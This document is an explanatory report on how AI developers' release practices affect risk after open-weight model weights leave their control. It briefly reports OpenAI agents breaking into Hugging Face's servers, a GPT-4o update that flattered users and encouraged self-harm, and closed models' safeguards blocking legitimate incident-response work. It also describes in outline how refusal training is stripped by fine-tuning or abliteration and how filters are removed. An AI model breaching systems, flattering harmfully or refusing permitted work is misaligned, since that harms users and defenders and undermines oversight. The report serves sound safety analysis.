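# How AI developers' release practices affect risk once they no longer control deployment

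## What a developer loses and keeps when model weights leave its hands

Developers of open-weight AI models let the public download the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released such models. A developer that does so gives up deployment control, which is the power to decide who runs a model, to see how people use it, and to change or withdraw it. It still controls its release practices, which are its decisions about what to release, when, to whom, on what terms and with what accompanying material. Whether those decisions can do much to limit harm has become a practical question as open-weight models have improved. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best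 closed ones by six months to a year.

### Weights, hosting and modified copies

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on servers it controls and offers hosted access through a website or an API (a channel by which one program calls another), so every request passes through the developer's system. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control your dealings with the helper, while an open-weight model is one you "take home and do whatever you want with."

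Intermediate arrangements, such as downloads for approved applicants only, lie between the two. Zhang draws the important line at public download and, following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists what changes there: access is broader, users can customise the model more and run it locally, and the developer can no longer rescind access or monitor use. These same changes make open weights both attractive and hazardous. Open-weight also differs from open-source. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the training code.

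A finished model is still easy to alter. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while someone else might use the same technique to undo refusal training. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to suppress the refusals. One popular method is called abliteration, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the best-known platform for hosting and distributing models. Each is a copy that someone other than the developer has altered. The figure counts listings, so it gives little indication of how many people use these models or for what.

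With data filtering, the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. For gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025, OpenAI filtered the training data for hazardous content, especially in biosecurity, and added refusal training (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Restoring missing knowledge takes more work than undoing refusal training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) noted that an attacker who wants to add a dangerous ability must assemble a suitable dataset and have the computing power and skill to train on it.

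### The powers that end with a download

When someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, the developer never sees their requests, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident back to a person. It also cannot ban the user, because there is no account to close. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a hosted service can authenticate users, limit how fast they send requests, and block them at any time. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company said that it had banned and reported the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because it could see the requests.

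Hosted services also run filters, separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. Seger and colleagues explain that someone who holds the weights can remove a filter by deleting a step in the code that runs the model, because the filter is not part of the model itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable but still think they are worth releasing alongside the weights. Labels that mark text or images as machine-made have the same weakness when the hosting service adds them after the model has produced its output.

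A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to repair or recall copies that others have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could publish a better version of that model, but it cannot replace the old one on other people's computers. A fix for an open-weight model works only if users choose to install it, and the users a developer most wants to reach may be the least willing to do so.

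A developer that holds every copy of a model can recall it quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time barring all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and announced the same day that it was removing both for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The shutdown covered everyone because Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic disputed the case for the order, and the episode is no evidence that the recall prevented any harm. If the two models' weights had been public, Anthropic could not have recalled them and could only have taken down its own download page.

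Hosting a model does not make it safe. In the same statement, Anthropic said it does not think any provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It had responded with monitoring and a rule that it would keep customer data for 30 days to study attacks. Hosting gives a developer the chance to notice a failure and respond. Publishing the weights takes that chance away and cannot be undone, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

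### The choices that remain

A developer that releases model weights must take most of its precautions beforehand. It decides which data to train on, whether to filter them, and how to train the model to refuse harmful requests or resist tampering. It can also run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it trains the model for misuse to see what an attacker could get from it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b and also examined whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general. Finally, the developer can decide not to release the weights.

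At release, the developer chooses how to provide access and what information to publish. A staged release widens access in steps, with time between them to learn and prepare defences. A gated download requires an application, an identity check or acceptance of terms. A licence can prohibit certain uses. The developer can also publish a model card, which states the model's uses, limits, tests and known hazards, and add safety tools for the people who will run the model.

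After release, the developer mostly depends on others to manage risk. It can stop distributing a version, publish a corrected one, warn users of a flaw, or ask a hosting platform to take down a modified copy. It can also support research on tracing where models have spread and how people have changed them, which Casper and colleagues count among the main unsolved technical problems. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) sensibly recommend that an organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has substantially better information or capability than others in the supply chain. Before release, that is usually the developer, which alone knows what went into the training. A hospital or bank that later installs the model knows far more about how its staff will use it.

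### Publication, theft and other people's servers

Weights can also leave without the developer's consent. An employee or approved user may leak them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, or an intruder may steal them. The developer then loses about as much control as it would through a deliberate release, but it may be less prepared. If it expected to host the model, it may have relied on filters and monitoring and left hazardous knowledge in the weights. A thief would get that knowledge without the filters or monitoring. A stolen copy retains only those practices described above that are built into the weights.

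A developer can lose control of some of a model's abilities even if it keeps the weights. In distillation, one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique, so the dispute is over whose outputs a firm may use. For the original developer, the result resembles a partial leak, because another firm now controls a model with some of the same abilities and has no obligation to reproduce the original's safeguards.

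Any company with servers can host published weights and sell access to them, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. The developer has still lost control, but the host can monitor, filter and ban if it chooses. How much misuse passes through such hosts depends partly on how much it costs to run the model without them. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not counting servers, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Tse and colleagues infer that misuse of the largest open-weight models is a danger mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right for people who must buy or rent their own hardware, though some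 attackers use other people's hardware instead.

Most evidence on release practices concerns deliberate publication. Researchers can download a published model, attack it, and count its copies, whereas stolen weights may circulate for a long time before outsiders know. Findings about safeguards inside the weights should apply reasonably well to stolen models, but those about licences, access gates and model cards hardly apply.

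### How a release practice could reduce harm

A practice might make the model less able to do harm, as data filtering aims to, or it might reduce the number of people who obtain the model. It might also give defenders time to prepare. If software companies get early access to a model that finds security flaws, they can fix some of them before attackers have the same tool. Early access can therefore be worthwhile even if everyone eventually gets the model.

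Finally, people who mean no harm can create risk by mistake. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which warn that someone may have altered and repackaged an open-weight model before an organisation obtains it. The two companies advise checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published.

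Carelessness can matter as much. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them scans, attempts with stolen keys and probes for exposed settings. One party sent it the full instructions for an automated attack tool that searched for other people's models to use in planning its break-ins. Such targets include model servers that owners installed themselves and left open by default. Safer default settings and clear installation instructions could help, and server owners have no reason to work around them.

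Misusers do have a reason, and for practices aimed at them a simple measure is useful. Take everyone who would misuse a given model in a given way if nothing stood in their way. Let *r* be the share who defeat the measure, for instance by fine-tuning away the refusals. Of those it stops, let *s* be the share who switch to another model that serves them equally well, which is called substitution. Then

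share of misuse prevented = (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*).

Suppose 60% of would-be misusers get past the measure (*r* = 0.6) and 70% of those it stops switch to another model (*s* = 0.7). Of 100 would-be misusers, 60 get past the measure, 28 switch, and 12 give up, so the measure prevents 12% of the misuse. These numbers are illustrative.

Because the two factors multiply, a poor value for either one limits how much the measure prevents. With *s* at 0.7, even a measure that nobody could defeat would prevent only 30%. And *s* depends largely on what other developers do. If enough of them adopted similar safeguards to bring it down to 0.35, the original, imperfect measure would prevent 26%, more than twice as much as before. This is one reason a practice that looks futile for a single developer may still reduce risk if many adopt it.

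The value of *r* also depends on whether people share modified copies, not only on how many have the skill to defeat a safeguard. Once one person has removed a model's safeguard and published the modified copy, everyone who can find that copy can use the model without the safeguard. A safeguard that most people cannot defeat may therefore last only until someone who can defeat it shares the result.

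The formula also counts people who fall back on a worse model as if they had given up, which overstates the benefit, and it ignores the value of delay. It treats all misusers as equally dangerous, too. Suppose the 60 who get through would have caused 95% of the harm, and the other 40 would have caused equal shares of the remaining 5%. The measure would then stop 12% of the misusers but prevent only 1.5% of the harm.

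Real values for *r* and *s* are scarce. Nobody knows how many would-be misusers there are, since they do not identify themselves and download counts do not separate them from other users. Laboratory tests measure something related to *r*, namely how much further training it takes to break a safeguard. Casper and colleagues observe that even where a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Those figures apply to someone who knows how to carry out the attack, and they do not show what share of misusers would know how or would bother. Estimating *s* would require knowing what people did after a model failed to help them, or what they would have done had it never been released. Marginal risk, the harm expected with a release minus the harm expected without it, given the other tools people already have, is hard to estimate for the same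 reason. OpenAI reported that on most of its biology evaluations some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. That suggests substitutes were available, but similar scores do not show that anyone switched.

As a result, studies often show only that a developer adopted a practice or that the practice changed how a model behaves, without showing that less harm occurred.

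### What restrictions cost

Every restriction on weights also limits people with good uses for them. Some research on models' internal workings requires direct access to the parameters, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a near-frontier model. A clinic or law firm with the weights can run a model on its own premises and keep its records there. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves.

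Safeguards on closed models can block defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its investigation, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company turned to open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. Later that month a group of companies made the general case for open models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They argued that open models broaden defence and let many teams find and repair flaws, but conceded that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's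 chief executive, replied that open weights seemed to him at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have a commercial interest, since many of the signatories build or sell services around open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. How often safeguards on hosted models block defenders, compared with how often they block attackers, is as poorly measured as *r* and *s*.

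## Which safety measures survive inside the weights

Anyone who downloads a model also gets the safeguards its developer trained into it through methods such as refusal training, data filtering and tamper-resistant training. Developers use tamper-resistant training to try to keep safeguards working when someone fine-tunes the model.

These measures can look equally good at release, because the unaltered model may give no useful answer to a dangerous question whichever measure the developer chose. Differences appear once people change the weights, and they depend mostly on whether the weights contain the hazardous knowledge at all.

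### Why hidden knowledge comes back cheaply

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Refusal training comes later, is tiny by comparison, and leaves that knowledge largely unchanged.

Refusal is also a general habit. A model that declines a thousand different questions about pathogens has learned one broad pattern rather than a thousand separate refusals. If further training weakens that pattern, many of the thousand answers become available together, without anyone supplying them. Facts the model never learned don't become available this way. Someone has to find correct text on each subject and train the model on it until the model learns it, and teaching it one fact does little to teach it the next.

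O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran an experiment that distinguishes suppressed knowledge from knowledge a model never learned. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, took a model that had learned about hazardous biology in ordinary training and suppressed that knowledge with a tamper-resistant method. They then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the knowledge soon returned. General encyclopaedia text is very unlikely to have taught the model to answer specialist questions about biological threats, so the answers were almost certainly in the weights all along. Models trained on filtered data gained nothing from the same fine-tuning.

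The result also helps explain how a company can weaken a safeguard by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

### How common modified copies are

The number of model copies with their refusals removed has grown. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News, found that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The CBS News count of more than 8,000 came later in the year. Developers were meanwhile releasing more open-weight models, which gave people more to modify, so the tenfold rise is not due to demand alone.

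Download figures are harder to find. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* includes some that the Financial Times got from the creator of a program people use to make such copies. He said that people had made more than 3,500 modified models with his software and that others had downloaded these 13 million times. Both numbers are self-reported, and he has an obvious interest in making his program look popular. Downloads can also overstate the number of users, since one person can fetch many versions and automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly. But the figure would have to be very wrong for the number of users to be small. If only one download in a hundred came from a separate person, that would still be 130,000 people.

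With so many copies in circulation, the share of would-be misusers who get past refusal training (*r* in the earlier formula) probably depends more on knowing where to find one than on skill.

Many people who download these copies mean no harm. WXXI News quotes a counterterrorism researcher who says police may use a modified model to simulate possible attacks, and the head of a security company who sees uses in cybersecurity research. Refusal training also still works in unaltered copies. If a business installs the official version of a model for its customers, the model will decline most plainly harmful requests, and a teenager who types something rash will usually be refused. This protection is useful, but it does little against the people developers most want to stop.

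### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo. One well-known method is circuit breaking, which works on a model's activations, the patterns of numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. The developer gathers a set of harmless texts and a set of hazardous ones. Write *h*(*x*) for the activations that a text *x* produced before the extra training, and *h*′(*x*) for those it produces afterwards. For harmless texts, the training keeps *h*′(*x*) close to *h*(*x*), so the model works as before. For hazardous texts, it pushes *h*′(*x*) towards a right angle with *h*(*x*):

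*h*′(*x*) · *h*(*x*) ≈ 0.

The dot product on the left measures how closely the directions of the two patterns match. When it is near zero, later layers receive a signal that bears little relation to the one they learned to use, and the model's answer becomes incoherent.

A second method, latent adversarial training, simulates attacks during training. The developer disturbs the model's activations in whatever way is most likely to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. The developer hopes that a model trained to withstand many small internal disturbances will also withstand the larger changes that fine-tuning makes.

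Such methods have a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that existing techniques could consistently be undone within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. In each step, the training software reads a small batch of text and adjusts the weights once. They chose circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, as their baseline because an earlier comparison had ranked it best. They left out another method, TAR, because it was delicate and took a lot of computation, and previous studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

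These failures probably occur because tamper-resistant training usually starts from a model that already has the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically lays a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters them. Circuit breaking produces a more thorough wrapper than refusal training does, but the WikiText result suggests that it still leaves the underlying abilities in place.

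### Filtering biology out of the training data

To find out whether filtering does better, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The models had the same design but differed in what the team had removed from their training data.

The filter had two stages. In the first, the team used a language model to draw up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any training document that contained at least two of these terms counted as suspect, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the second, a classifier, which is a small model trained to sort documents, separated the suspect documents that concerned dangerous biology from those that only used some of the same words. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing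 power that went into training the model, so the extra computing is unlikely to deter a developer.

For the main training phase, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the total. For the shorter final phase, they compared this rule, which removed 9.36% of documents, with a milder one that kept flagged documents if the classifier rated them harmless. The milder rule removed only 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents.

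The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and reverse genetics. The questions themselves are harmless, but a model that can answer them is more likely to contain dangerous knowledge too. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version that never shows the model the options together.

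The filtered models scored at about chance level on that second version. The team saw no loss on tests of common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and subjects other than biology.

They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the hazardous subjects. This ran for roughly 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as the earlier methods. Circuit breaking and filtering, each used alone, compare as follows.

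| Test by O'Brien and colleagues | Circuit breaking | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, unaltered model | Slightly better of the two | Well below the unfiltered model, but slightly worse than circuit breaking |
| Questions without visible options, unaltered model | Slightly worse of the two | About the level of chance |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Knowledge returns quickly | No change |
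| Fine-tuning on hazardous-biology text | Gives way early | Substantial resistance up to 10,000 steps |
| Answer supplied in a passage with the question | Model has trouble using the passage | Model answers well |
| Fine-tuning and a supplied passage together | Fails | Fails |

Filtering and circuit breaking perform about equally well on the unaltered model. A developer that tested only the version it was about to publish would have no reason to prefer filtering, and might pick circuit breaking for its better multiple-choice score.

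### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware, software and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. The attack used 305 million tokens, equal to about 0.06% of the models' training data.

*Deep Ignorance* puts more weight on the difficulty of getting the text. The WMDP question sets and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to build, and those are deliberately mild. Assembling dangerous documents would need someone who could tell correct instructions from wrong ones, and people with that expertise have less need of a chatbot's help. This is a stronger argument than the step count, though the paper leaves open how the effort of collecting such text relates to the ability an attacker would gain from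 it.

One published copy would remove this obstacle for everyone else, as it does with refusals. Publication may be less likely here, though, because a group that has spent heavily on a weapon has reasons to keep its tools private. People who remove refusals, by contrast, often do it as a hobby or on principle and share the results freely.

The experiment has limits that matter for today's models. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were weak even for their size, and the team never trained them to hold a conversation. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related facts that the filter let through. The attacks also give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, since a more skilled one might recover more with fewer resources.

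Besides filtering out hazardous documents, the team tried training the models on false biology. They had another model rewrite those documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Some models scored higher on the hazardous questions afterwards, perhaps because text that only sounded like biology helped them guess.

### Facts can be filtered more easily than behaviour

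Filtering training data appears to help keep dangerous knowledge out of a model but to work badly for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise and avoid it. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, raised a similar concern in The Irish Times, saying that a model that has never seen dangerous material may be too "naive" to notice when someone is using it maliciously.

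O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, from almost any text, because neither requires precise information. The steps of a laboratory procedure are precise and appear in few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. This hypothesis fits the results so far. It would mean that Ethayarajh's objection and the biology results can both be right, because a filtered model may go along with a would-be poisoner's request but give useless advice.

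### When the user supplies the missing text

A model that never learned a fact in training can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking had trouble even with the abstract, because the method disrupts how a model processes hazardous text wherever it comes from. Combining the two measures therefore protects against more attacks than either does alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

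This weakness matters in practice because many people now run models with search tools. The team replies that if a search engine can find the dangerous text, a person can find it too, and the model adds little. That holds for looking up a fact, but less well for a beginner who has found a technical paper and can't follow it, since explaining difficult documents is one of the things language models do best. How much filtering protects in such a case depends on how much of the hazardous know-how is publicly available and how much of the difficulty lies in understanding it.

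### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

In late 2026, Chinese developers began using filtering to limit their models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced offensive abilities, while the Chinese government was proposing export controls on AI tools for cyberattacks.

Moonshot gave the most informative figures. In October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training and kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still outscored its predecessor, Kimi K3. Nobody had independently verified the results.

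*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary written with some help from AI, gives more detail. Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at hacking as its later training grew, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security material scattered through the general data and to security exercises among the tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success. It removed both. In the test, the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

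Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four out of five. That remaining success rate seems more relevant for an attacker who can try many targets. In Moonshot's favour, a harder test might have shown a wider gap, because the unfiltered version was already near the top of the scale, where differences between models shrink.

It is even less certain that the reduction would last. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, and the data removal that Maier describes applied to the later stages of training, so the weights may still contain whatever K3 learned about security in its original pretraining. If so, K3.1 Pro is closer to a model that has had less practice than to one that never learned the subject, and the experiments on biology give little reason to expect it to resist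 fine-tuning. The two scores compare the models as Moonshot trained them. A test of how quickly an outsider could close the gap would be more informative about the risk of publishing the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluated the predecessor, Kimi K3, in a report published by NIST, the US standards agency. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work during the tests. Moonshot's turn to the training data is understandable, since K3's refusals did little in this area even before anyone altered them.

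Tencent (2026) announced its model Hy4 on 4 November and said the weights and system cards (documents on a model's abilities and safety tests) would follow within days. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company left out training material on exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). It kept material on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, as UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* reports, and its own researchers found no significant concerns about cyberattacks in the areas they tested.

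These reports show that Tencent adopted filtering, but they give no score for an unfiltered Hy4, so the effect of filtering is unknown. Curiously, Tencent described filtering for hacking, where the evidence that the method works is weaker than for biology. On biology, it said that Hy4 has substantial knowledge but is worse than the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, a limit that a user's fine-tuning or better tools might raise.

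### Why hacking is harder to leave out

The difference in subject only partly explains why a biology model performed at the level of chance while a coding model reached 81%. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Moonshot filtered at a later stage. Still, there are good reasons to expect filtering to be less effective against hacking.

Much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill. To fix a bug, a programmer has to work out how code handles unexpected input, and an attacker can use the same understanding to find weaknesses. A developer could remove every document that mentions exploits from the training data and still have a model that reads code closely, notices mistakes and tests its guesses. Removing those abilities as well would ruin the model as a coding assistant.

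The attacker also usually has the relevant text. In Moonshot's test, the model received the source code and a hint, much as the filtered biology models received an abstract containing the answer. Filtering is weakest when the model is given such text, as is normally possible with open-source software.

Hacking is also easier for a model to practice than biology. A model can run an attack on a test machine, see at once whether it worked, and try again thousands of times, whereas a biological experiment needs a laboratory, materials and days or weeks of waiting. A shortage of good training text may protect a filtered biology model, but someone retraining a filtered coding model would have plenty, because security researchers publish flaws, exercises and worked solutions as part of their job.

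Removing offensive material still has some value. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that it balances cost and effectiveness well, though he called it imperfect. A 9.5-point drop may also matter more to a novice, who can't fix a failed attempt, than to a professional who only needs the model to do most of the work.

### What defenders lose

Defenders are trained in the subjects that Tencent left out. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. Analysts reverse-engineer malicious software, and busy software teams often won't fix a flaw promptly until they see a working exploit. A model that can find a vulnerability but can't demonstrate it may leave defenders with long lists of possible problems and no way to tell which are serious.

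Biologists can also expect filtered models to be somewhat less useful. One subject in the WMDP-Bio test is viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genetic material into cells, which researchers also use in gene therapy. School-level and general-knowledge tests would not show whether a filtered model had become less useful to those researchers.

A test by the Israeli company A Security shows some of what is at stake for defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company ran seven models in its own attack system against web applications it had built with planted flaws. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, finding 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. The figures leave out several other costs of a full scan, and A Security was testing models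 for a product of its own. Still, a small organisation that cannot afford a team of specialists might be able to afford a system like this, which depends on the model being good at attack.

The result has the opposite implication for Moonshot and Tencent. An attacker who finds a filtered model unhelpful could apparently switch easily to DeepSeek's model or GLM-5.3, the other open-weight entrant. Defenders who rely on the filtered model lose some of its help whether or not attackers switch. If more developers filtered their models, both attackers and defenders would have fewer substitutes.

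Moonshot argued for leaving some ability in, telling The Indian Express that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Hugging Face's use of open models against OpenAI's runaway agents has become the standard example. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, cited it in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, and Wei (2026) used it in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. However, the problem in that case was blocked requests, and a filtered model would probably have accepted the work, though it might have done it less well.

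Defenders could recover part of what filtering removes by giving the model the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar approach for closed models, in which developers would connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive documents and give only trusted users access to the library. Nobody can restrict access this way for an open-weight model, and an attacker can attach the same kind of library.

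## Testing a model and deciding whether to publish its weights

After training a model and building in whatever safeguards it can, a developer has to decide whether to let the public download the weights. It can't undo a release, so it needs to judge beforehand how much harm the release would add. Developers mostly do this by testing how much the model could help someone determined to misuse it, and comparing that with the help that person could already get elsewhere.

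### Marginal risk in six steps

That comparison is meant to measure the release's marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a six-step procedure.

An analyst first specifies who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. For spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one victim, the threat might be a small criminal group writing to a company's accountants. The analyst then asks how much of this fraud already happens without open models, and what already stops it, such as email filters. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of how much risk open models add. A model that writes better emails adds little if the filters would catch them anyway. The analyst next considers how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models, and finally states the assumptions and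 uncertainties behind the answer.

The estimated risk of a release depends on what the analyst compares it with. Open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can an internet search. Two researchers who agree about the model's answers may therefore disagree about the risk if only one of them compares the model with internet search. A developer might also compare publishing the weights with offering the same model as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since people get past its safeguards too.

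Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. In the first, people use image models to make sexual pictures of someone without that person's consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, and by 2020 people had used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to generate more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made the problem considerably worse because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared a fine-tuned model, others needed no skill to use it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to contain the general models, but that platforms and police could act against the fine-tuned ones and the images.

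The second case was the automated search for flaws in software. The team judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, the team knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same technology with better access to their own systems.

That judgement dates from February 2024 and rested on the team's stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. This assumption now looks doubtful. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. The net effect on security is still uncertain, because defenders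 can use such a model to find and repair flaws first. Even so, a finding of low marginal risk needs an expiry date, which an analyst can set in the sixth step.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the six studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that the risk is small, but it does not show that either.

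A developer could complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish, because the procedure gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release. It also covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before August 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. As the previous section explained, refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI therefore ran a worst-case fine-tuning test on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, before publishing the weights.

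*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* considers an attacker who has strong technical skills, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing this attacker, the researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and gave both versions tools such as a web browser. They described the method only in outline and kept the altered models private.

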